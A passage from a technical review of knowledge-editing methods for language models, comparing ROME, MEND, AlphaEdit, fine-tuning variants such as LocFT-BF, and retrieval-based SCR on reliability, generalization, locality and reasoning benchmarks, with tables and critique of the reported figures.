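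After a series of edits, reliability on the reasoning model was 1 per cent for ROME, 0 for MEND and 46 for AlphaEdit. On false facts from WikiData_counterfact, ROME's reliability fell from 30 per cent after one edit to 0 after the series, while AlphaEdit's rose from 31 to 33. AlphaEdit's generalization rose during the series on both datasets, from 24 to 35 per cent on zsRE and from 5 to 14 on WikiData_counterfact. Because it also rose on the Instruct model, many similar edits may teach the model to answer this kind of question with a short name, whatever the wording.

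Ren and colleagues compare AlphaEdit's average over the four editing scores on the reasoning model (24.2) and the Instruct model (35.5). The Instruct average comes from about 1,300 edits, but the reasoning average seems to come from only 100, because the scores behind it are whole numbers. The Instruct model averaged 42.5 after 50 edits and about 45 after 200, so with equal numbers of edits the gap would be closer to 20 points than to 11.

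Part of the gap could come from the different token limits, since Ren and colleagues stopped the Instruct model after 50 tokens but allowed the reasoning model 1,024. In one of the QAEdit study's tests on Llama-3-8B, letting answers run on was alone enough to halve ROME's score. Testing an Instruct model with 1,024 tokens, or a reasoning model made to answer at once, would show how much of the gap comes from reasoning training and how much from length.

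The gap also nearly disappears on ELKEN, the dataset of whole events. After AlphaEdit wrote in a single event, the reasoning model answered 14.3 per cent of the questions about it correctly and the Instruct model 14.6 per cent. After the full series, the figures were 12.2 and 14.2 per cent. Both models did badly, so there was little room for a difference.

According to the paper's appendix, its locality scores measure the percentage of answers that are correct, not the percentage left unchanged by editing. The reasoning model scored 15.5 before editing. After one edit with AlphaEdit it scored 13.5, so it kept most of what it knew. After one edit with ROME it scored 3.0, a loss of about four-fifths of its correct answers. The Instruct model lost about half of its correct answers with ROME.

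### How the written reasoning undoes an edit

Ren and colleagues read some of the failures and found that the edit often produced the right first tokens, but the reasoning then moved away from them. They attribute this to the model "reflecting" outdated knowledge. In their main example, the edit changes the father of Eteocles to Dagobert. The failure develops in four steps.

1. The reasoning opens with "Dagobert?", so the edit has changed the first tokens as intended.
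2. The model immediately writes "Wait, no" and describes Eteocles as a king of the Franks whose father was probably Clovis I.
3. It claims to recall that Eteocles was one of Clovis's four sons, and dismisses Dagobert as a later king.
4. It gives Clovis I as the final answer.

Eteocles is a figure from Greek myth whose father was Oedipus, so the model has not returned to the old fact. Dagobert was the name of several Frankish kings. The edit seems to have made the model treat Eteocles as Frankish, which then led it to a more plausible Frankish father during reasoning. Side effects of the edit on other facts about Eteocles would explain this better than outdated knowledge does.

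Another of their cases fits the description better. The edit places the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model's reasoning starts with Hornax, then treats it as the star's name, and ends with the true constellation, Hercules. Ren and colleagues class this case as hallucination because the model invented an explanation to reconcile the two names. In a third case, the edit makes Darius III the spouse of Atreus. The reasoning first treats this as true, then identifies Atreus as a Greek name and ends with the conclusion that no spouse is on record.

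ROME and similar methods make such failures likely because they optimise only for what comes right after the prompt. When the model reasons, it then checks the fact in other ways, for instance by asking who Dagobert was, and an edit tied to Eteocles's name does not change what the model retrieves for Dagobert. The model may drop the new answer at each check. If that happens at one check in ten, only 59 per cent of edits survive five checks. Ren and colleagues suggest instead that reasoning models store knowledge in a more distributed way, but they don't test this or report how often each kind of failure occurs.

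Ordinary chat models have a related weakness. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes an edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct that answers a plain question correctly but reverts to its original answer when the prompt also contains "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The study covered three models, and most of the editing methods it tested were vulnerable to such prompts. The researchers wrote these prompts themselves, but a reasoning model can generate similar text while working toward an answer.

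*CRANE* (2026) reports a closer parallel in reasoning models that also take images. When an edit contradicts the image, the model rejects the new fact in its written reasoning, even if the edit is correctly stored. This supports the idea that reasoning can override an edit, but the contrary evidence comes from the image, so it doesn't show that a model's own memory of the old fact would be enough to override one. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same failures as Ren and colleagues in nearly the same words. It appears to be an earlier version of their study, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

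### Mathematics after 10 and 100 edits

Editing could also damage the model's reasoning. Ren and colleagues tested the edited reasoning model on five sets of mathematics problems, most of them from competitions.

| Method | Edits | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.4 | 25.6 | 68.7 | 83.2 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| ROME | 10 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
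| ROME | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 10 | 36.6 | 26.6 | 69.4 | 85.2 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 35.3 | 25.9 | 69.5 | 81.4 | 53.5 | 53.1 |
| MEND | 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ROME does little damage after ten edits but causes total or near-total collapse by 100, the same pattern Li and colleagues found on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. MEND destroys the model within ten edits. With RECT, which trims ROME's updates, the reported average falls 8.4 points after ten edits, mostly because of an AMC score of 33.02, which is identical to the AIME 2024 score and may be a copying error. If it is, and the true AMC score was close to ROME's, the average fell by less than two points.

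AlphaEdit leaves the mathematics scores almost unchanged after 100 edits, but fewer than half of its edits to facts succeed on the same model. So a general loss of reasoning ability can't explain the failed edits.

Scores on harder factual questions are more sensitive to editing. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, the unedited model scored 28.8, slightly better than guessing. Ten ROME edits lowered this to 18.7, which is below chance, so the model may sometimes have failed to give a usable answer. With AlphaEdit, the model scored 25.8 after ten edits and 24.8 after 100. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its score with AlphaEdit stayed within a point of the original 46.1.

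Ren and colleagues' measure of internal disturbance doesn't predict these results well. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, agreement with the original 100 strongest directions at layer 30 was 0.45 on the reasoning model and 0.98 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reasoning model was badly disrupted by this measure, but it still solved mathematics problems about as well as before.

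## Do fine-tuning and retrieval do better?

Fine-tuning and retrieval usually do better than specialised editing methods beyond a few dozen edits. Ordinary fine-tuning can write 3,000 facts into a 7B or 8B model and leave most of its general ability intact. No specialised editing method did this on all three models tested. Retrieval puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. Models answer questions that follow from the new fact far better with retrieval than with AlphaEdit, but every answer takes longer.

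### Why fine-tuning looked weak

The original papers treated fine-tuning as a baseline that editing methods should outperform, although it outscored ROME and MEND on 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J. Later editing studies mostly did the same. Yang and colleagues argue that those studies tested an unusual kind of fine-tuning.

FT-L, the version of fine-tuning used in many comparisons, has a problem of its own because it computes its loss only on the last token of the answer. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and its last token is "pola", the model learns to finish the name but not to start it. FT-M corrects this by training on the whole answer.

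The other problem is the order of training. Editing studies trained on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved to the next and never returned. Ordinary fine-tuning passes over the whole dataset several times, usually in small batches. Yang and colleagues call the first order depth-first and the second breadth-first.

A model with two weights shows why the order matters. Its output is the sum of its two inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and both weights start at zero. Fact A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and fact B requires 0 for (1, 1). Training on A until it fits gives the weights (1, 0). Training on B until it fits then moves them to (0.5, −0.5), which halves the output for A. Depth-first training stops there. Repeating A and then B gives (0.75, −0.75), and each further pass halves the remaining error on A. After five passes in total, the output for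 A is 0.97 and the weights are close to (1, −1), which fits both facts exactly.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect by switching only the training order, keeping the batch size at one. The table gives their zsRE results, with depth-first training before the arrow and breadth-first after it. AdaLoRA trains small added matrices. Before editing, the capability scores were 57.3 for LLaMA3-8B, 44.8 for Mistral-7B and 58.5 for Qwen2.5-7B.

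| Method | Model | Reliability | Generalization | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | LLaMA3-8B | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 |
| FT-M | Mistral-7B | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 |
| FT-M | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 |
| AdaLoRA | LLaMA3-8B | 3.8 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 69.7 | 44.8 → 49.9 |
| AdaLoRA | Mistral-7B | 2.5 → 88.5 | 2.4 → 74.7 | 25.4 → 41.3 |
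| AdaLoRA | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 → 90.6 | 2.5 → 54.0 | 53.5 → 51.2 |

Training order affected AdaLoRA the most. Its depth-first scores were low enough to make the method look ineffective, but it can learn about nine in ten of the facts in the other order. FT-L stayed near zero in both orders because its loss covers only the last token, and more passes over the data don't fix that.

Overwriting explains the depth-first failures. Yang and colleagues divided 1,000 zsRE facts into five groups of 200 and trained FT-M on LLaMA3-8B one group at a time. After the last group, the model answered 96 per cent of that group correctly but about half of the first. It had learned the earlier facts and then lost them, so too little training can't explain the failures. With breadth-first training, all five groups reached at least 97 per cent after five passes.

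The order alone did not protect general ability. FT-M still left LLaMA3-8B 18 points below its original capability score and Mistral-7B scoring no better than guessing. With a batch size of one, every step follows the gradient of a single sentence, including the quirks of its wording. Larger batches average out much of that. They raised FT-M's capability score above AdaLoRA's but slightly reduced generalization.

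### LocFT-BF: where to train

LocFT-BF (localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline) trains only one part of the model, using small batches and repeated passes. To find the best part, Yang and colleagues trained one layer at a time on 1,000 zsRE facts. For each layer, they compared training the whole layer, the attention block, the whole MLP, the MLP's up-projection matrix, and its down-projection matrix.

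Almost every location gave near-perfect reliability, so the choice depended on generalization and general capability. Generalization was highest in early layers (roughly 3 to 8), fell in the middle of the model and partly recovered around layers 20 to 25. Training a whole layer or MLP generalized better than training one matrix but reduced general capability more. Training the later layers preserved general capability best.

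Yang and colleagues prioritized capability over generalization because they reasoned that more varied training text could improve generalization later. They chose the down-projection matrix in layer 22 for LLaMA3-8B and in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B. On LLaMA3-8B, generalization was best in a range of layers that includes ROME's usual layer 5, so LocFT-BF gives up some generalization by design when it tunes layer 22.

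The next table shows LocFT-BF's scores after 3,000 edits. "Best rival" is the highest score among MEMIT, RECT, AlphaEdit, RLEdit, UltraEdit and WISE on each measure.

| Dataset | Model | Reliability | Best rival | Generalization | Best rival | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 66.7 | 75.8 | 59.4 | 57.0 |
| zsRE | Mistral-7B | 98.9 | 40.4 | 49.6 | 23.4 | 42.7 |
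| zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B | 98.9 | 54.6 | 74.4 | 47.6 | 59.1 |
| CounterFact | LLaMA3-8B | 99.7 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 48.5 | 57.1 |
| CounterFact | Mistral-7B | 99.7 | 57.6 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 41.5 |
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7 | 68.4 | 11.8 | 40.9 | 58.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | LLaMA3-8B | 98.9 | 72.7 | 73.8 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| WikiBigEdit | Mistral-7B | 98.9 | 60.8 | 75.0 | 46.5 | 42.4 |
| WikiBigEdit | Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4 | 74.2 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 59.8 |

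Reliability is at least 98.9 per cent in every case and averages 33.7 points above the best competing method. Selecting the layers on zsRE can't explain these scores, because they are just as high on the other two datasets. Capability hardly changed on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It fell by two to three points on Mistral-7B, which most competing methods damaged badly.

LocFT-BF's weak point is generalization, especially on CounterFact. The "paraphrases" in that test are mostly the original prompt with irrelevant text in front of it. In one example, an unrelated name and a list number come before "What sport does Dave Winfield play? They play". MEMIT and AlphaEdit account for this by optimizing each value with several random prefixes, while LocFT-BF was trained only on the bare prompt.

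When Yang and colleagues added five prefixed versions of each prompt to LocFT-BF's training data, its generalization rose to 50.9 on LLaMA3-8B, 49.7 on Mistral-7B and 44.9 on Qwen2.5-7B. That put it ahead of MEMIT on all three, though by only 2.5 points on LLaMA3-8B.

On two of the models, the choice of software affected generalization even more than the prefixes did. Yang and colleagues also ran LocFT-BF in LlamaFactory, a widely used fine-tuning library, and reached 71.5 on LLaMA3-8B and 58.6 on Mistral-7B, apparently without the extra prompts. They suggest that the two programs average the loss differently, one over tokens and the other over examples. The generalization scores in the table therefore depend on the software and prompts as well as the method.

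Restricting training to one location isn't always necessary either. On Qwen2.5-7B with zsRE, training all the weights generalized better than LocFT-BF (84.7 against 74.4) and had the same capability score, although it badly damaged LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B.

As in the 72B run, the tests include no portability questions or other questions about the edited subjects. A model that reproduces 3,000 new answers may therefore still have lost much of what it knew about those subjects.

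### Is it fair to train on all the edits at once?

LocFT-BF trains on all 3,000 facts together and can make repeated passes over them, while the other methods process the facts in a stream and cannot revisit them. Repeated passes prevent overwriting, so the comparison gives LocFT-BF the most important advantage.

Yang and colleagues reply that real updates seldom arrive strictly one by one, and that fine-tuning can still be used when they do. The operator adds each new fact to the earlier ones and trains the model on the whole set again. If a short delay is acceptable, the operator can collect several new facts and retrain less often.

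Retraining time can be estimated from the reported 0.27 seconds per zsRE edit on LLaMA3-8B, assuming that it grows in proportion to the number of facts. One run over 3,000 facts would take about 14 minutes. Retraining after every new fact, from the first to the 3,000th, would take two weeks of computing in total, but retraining after every hundred would take three and a half hours. With 100,000 stored facts, each retraining would take seven and a half hours, or a little over one hour at LlamaFactory's speed.

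The reply therefore works for daily or weekly updates but is weaker for immediate ones. It is also based on the resources required, not on an experiment with a growing set of facts. A fairer comparison would restart the rival methods from the original weights too, for instance by applying MEMIT to the full accumulated set in one batch. MEMIT did well with 10,000 facts at once on GPT-J, although the scoring was lenient.

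Retraining also requires the operator to keep the original weights and a text copy of every edit, and those copies are most of what the operator would need for retrieval.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt before the question and relies on the model to use it. Cohen and colleagues tried the simplest form as a baseline for RippleEdits. For the edit that makes Dora the mother of Anna, they began the prompt with "Imagine that Dora would have been the mother of Anna" and then asked about Anna's siblings. They used "Imagine" because many of the edits are false and conflict with what the model learned in training.

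On the original LLaMA-7B, this one sentence beat ROME by 29 points on average.

| RippleEdits test, LLaMA-7B | ROME | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|
| Random subjects, average of all criteria | 48.7 | 82.5 |
| Random subjects, logical generalization | 54.3 | 71.1 |
| Random subjects, relation specificity | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| Popular subjects, logical generalization | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Popular subjects, relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |
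| Recent facts, compositionality I | 47.8 | 74.8 |

In-context editing also had milder failures than ROME. When an in-context edit failed, the model declined to answer in 71 per cent of cases and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 18 per cent. For ROME, the figures were 45 and 34.5 per cent.

Two features of the test favour the prompt. The evaluator always supplies the right fact, so the system doesn't have to retrieve it from among thousands of others. Cohen and colleagues also scored only successful edits, so their results don't show how often the prompt fails to change the answer.

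That failure is common on newer models. In *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same "Imagine that" prompt on CounterFact, alongside two methods that add worked examples. IKE shows the model examples that repeat the new fact, reword it, or give similar facts that should not change. DR-IKE, their own method, trains a small network to decide which examples of unchanged facts to include and how many.

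| Model | Method | New answer given | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts kept | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | "Imagine that" | 61 | 34 | 43 | 2.0 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IKE | 76 | 67 | 76 | 6.5 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DR-IKE | 89 | 81 | 66 | 3.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Imagine that" | 48 | 26 | 33 | 2.4 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IKE | 75 | 69 | 78 | 6.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DR-IKE | 89 | 77 | 70 | 4.2 s |

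With only 100 test facts, each score has a margin of error of up to ten points, but the gap between the bare sentence and the other two methods is much larger. The model apparently learns from examples when to apply the new fact and when to ignore it.

DR-IKE's shorter prompts save time and produce the new answer more often, but they preserve fewer neighbouring facts than IKE's on both models. DR-IKE's training may be the cause, because it rewards the network when the model gives the new answer and penalises it when it doesn't, regardless of whether other facts survive.

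### SCR: finding the right fact first

Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR) adds the search that Cohen and colleagues' test left out. An edit consists of adding a sentence to a text file. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* and *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) describe what happens when a question arrives:

1. Contriever, a separate network that turns text into vectors, finds the stored sentences closest in meaning to the question.
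2. The language model judges whether any of them is relevant. If none is, it answers from its own knowledge.
3. Otherwise, the model receives the question, the chosen sentence and an instruction on how to use it, and writes its answer.

Ren and colleagues tested SCR and weight editors on the same questions. The table compares SCR with AlphaEdit, the best weight editor on these models, after the full series of edits. The locality column gives the percentage of correct answers.

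| Model and dataset | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zsRE | none | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| | AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| | SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, WikiData_counterfact | none | 0.2 | 0.4 | 30.2 | 3.9 |
| | AlphaEdit | 30.5 | 25.6 | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| | SCR | 88.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 | 32.9 |
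| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, zsRE | none | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| | AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| | SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

On zsRE, portability improves the most in relative terms with both models. The model can use a sentence in the prompt at every step of its answer, so it can combine the new fact with others, whereas an edit to one matrix takes effect mainly where the subject's name appears. This difference probably also explains the gap between 90 and 46 on the reasoning model, which can reread the sentence whenever its reasoning casts doubt on the new answer. SCR still answers fewer than half of the portability questions correctly.

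SCR also depends less on the model family than AlphaEdit does. Its reliability on zsRE was 80.7 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 88.4 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, two models on which AlphaEdit fails.

On ELKEN, the dataset of whole events, SCR answered 53 per cent of questions about the events correctly with both the Instruct and the reasoning model, about four times as many as AlphaEdit. Part of that lead comes from SCR receiving the original description of each event, whereas the weight editors received only separate facts that GPT-4o had extracted from it, without any details the extraction missed.

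Ren and colleagues state in their abstract that retrieval beats every parameter-editing method in all the conditions they evaluated. This holds for the averages but not for every score. With a single zsRE edit on Qwen3-14B, SCR's reliability was 49.3 per cent, below ROME's 68.5. SCR rose to 85.4 per cent on that model after the full series of edits, even though it then had far more sentences to search.

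Adding weight edits to SCR did not help. After the full zsRE series on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit with SCR had slightly lower reliability than SCR alone, at 81.9 per cent, and much lower portability, at 26.8 compared with 46.4. After only ten edits, ROME with SCR scored 25.4 on portability, compared with 47.9 for SCR alone. The edits had evidently weakened the model's ability to reason from text in its prompt.

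It is unclear whether SCR or LocFT-BF is better, because Yang and colleagues tested no retrieval baseline and Ren and colleagues did not test LocFT-BF. On zsRE, LocFT-BF reached 99.0 per cent reliability and 75.8 per cent generalization on LLaMA3-8B, while SCR reached 84.4 and 75.6 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. The scoring, model versions and number of edits all differ, so the similar generalization scores could easily be a coincidence. The most useful next test would be to give both methods the same portability questions.

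### What retrieval costs

SCR shifts computation from editing to answering. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ren and colleagues found that each edit took 14.07 seconds with AlphaEdit and almost no time with SCR. With 1,000 stored facts, SCR took 1.75 seconds to answer each question, compared with 0.83 seconds for the AlphaEdit model.

The extra 0.92 seconds per question cancels the saving after about 15 questions per edit. A busy public service would pass that number within minutes, while a rarely consulted archive would stay below it. Compared with LocFT-BF, which takes 0.27 seconds per edit, SCR loses its advantage in computing time after about 300 questions per 1,000 edits. These figures are for 50-token answers. Most of the added time probably comes before the answer begins, so the relative delay should be smaller for longer answers.

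Prompt length is a minor problem for SCR. Retrieving ten sentences instead of one added less than a tenth of a second and barely changed memory use. Prompt length matters more for methods such as IKE, whose examples take up context in every question.

Retrieval errors are the more serious limit. Ren and colleagues varied the number of stored facts and the number of sentences retrieved, and measured reliability over 100 edits.

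| Stored facts | One sentence | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 86 | 91 | 88 |

The SCR paper describes its results as robust, but with three sentences, reliability fell by nine points when the store grew from 100 to 1,000 facts. In the paper's main series, it fell from 97.0 per cent with ten facts to 84.4 with about 1,300. A stronger search method might remove much of the decline. SCR therefore gets worse as edits accumulate, as weight editors do, although a larger store can't damage the model itself. LocFT-BF has reached 100,000 edits, but nobody has published SCR results at that scale.

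Retrieval can also change answers that should stay the same, even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. On zsRE, 65 per cent of SCR's answers to locality questions kept their exact wording after one edit, and 46 per cent did after the full series, compared with 1.3 per cent for AlphaEdit. Many of the locality questions concern the edited subject, so the model may use a stored sentence about that subject even when it has nothing to do with the question.

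Any other text in the conversation can also weaken the retrieved sentence's effect on the answer. In HalluEditBench, models edited in context were among the most likely to change their answer when the user insisted it was wrong.

### When a weight change is still worth making

If the weights are closed, as with most commercial models, outside users can change only the prompt. Nafee and colleagues study only that case. Changing open weights makes sense when the model has to run without a search system, for example offline on a small device, or when it answers so many questions that the delay on each would together outweigh the effort of retraining. Ren and colleagues present SCR as a reference point, not a replacement for weight editing, which they say could still work under carefully limited conditions.

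For updates of this kind, LocFT-BF is currently better supported by evidence than ROME, MEMIT or MEND. Those three methods remain more useful for studying how models store facts, which is what ROME was designed for. Using a formula to change one matrix at one token lets researchers test a specific hypothesis about how that matrix works, whereas retrieving a sentence doesn't show where the model stores its own answer.

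Even there, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stored the original fact. Yang and colleagues could write new answers into almost any layer, so success at layer 5 shows only that a change there can control the answer. Locating the original fact also requires experiments on the unedited model, such as causal tracing.
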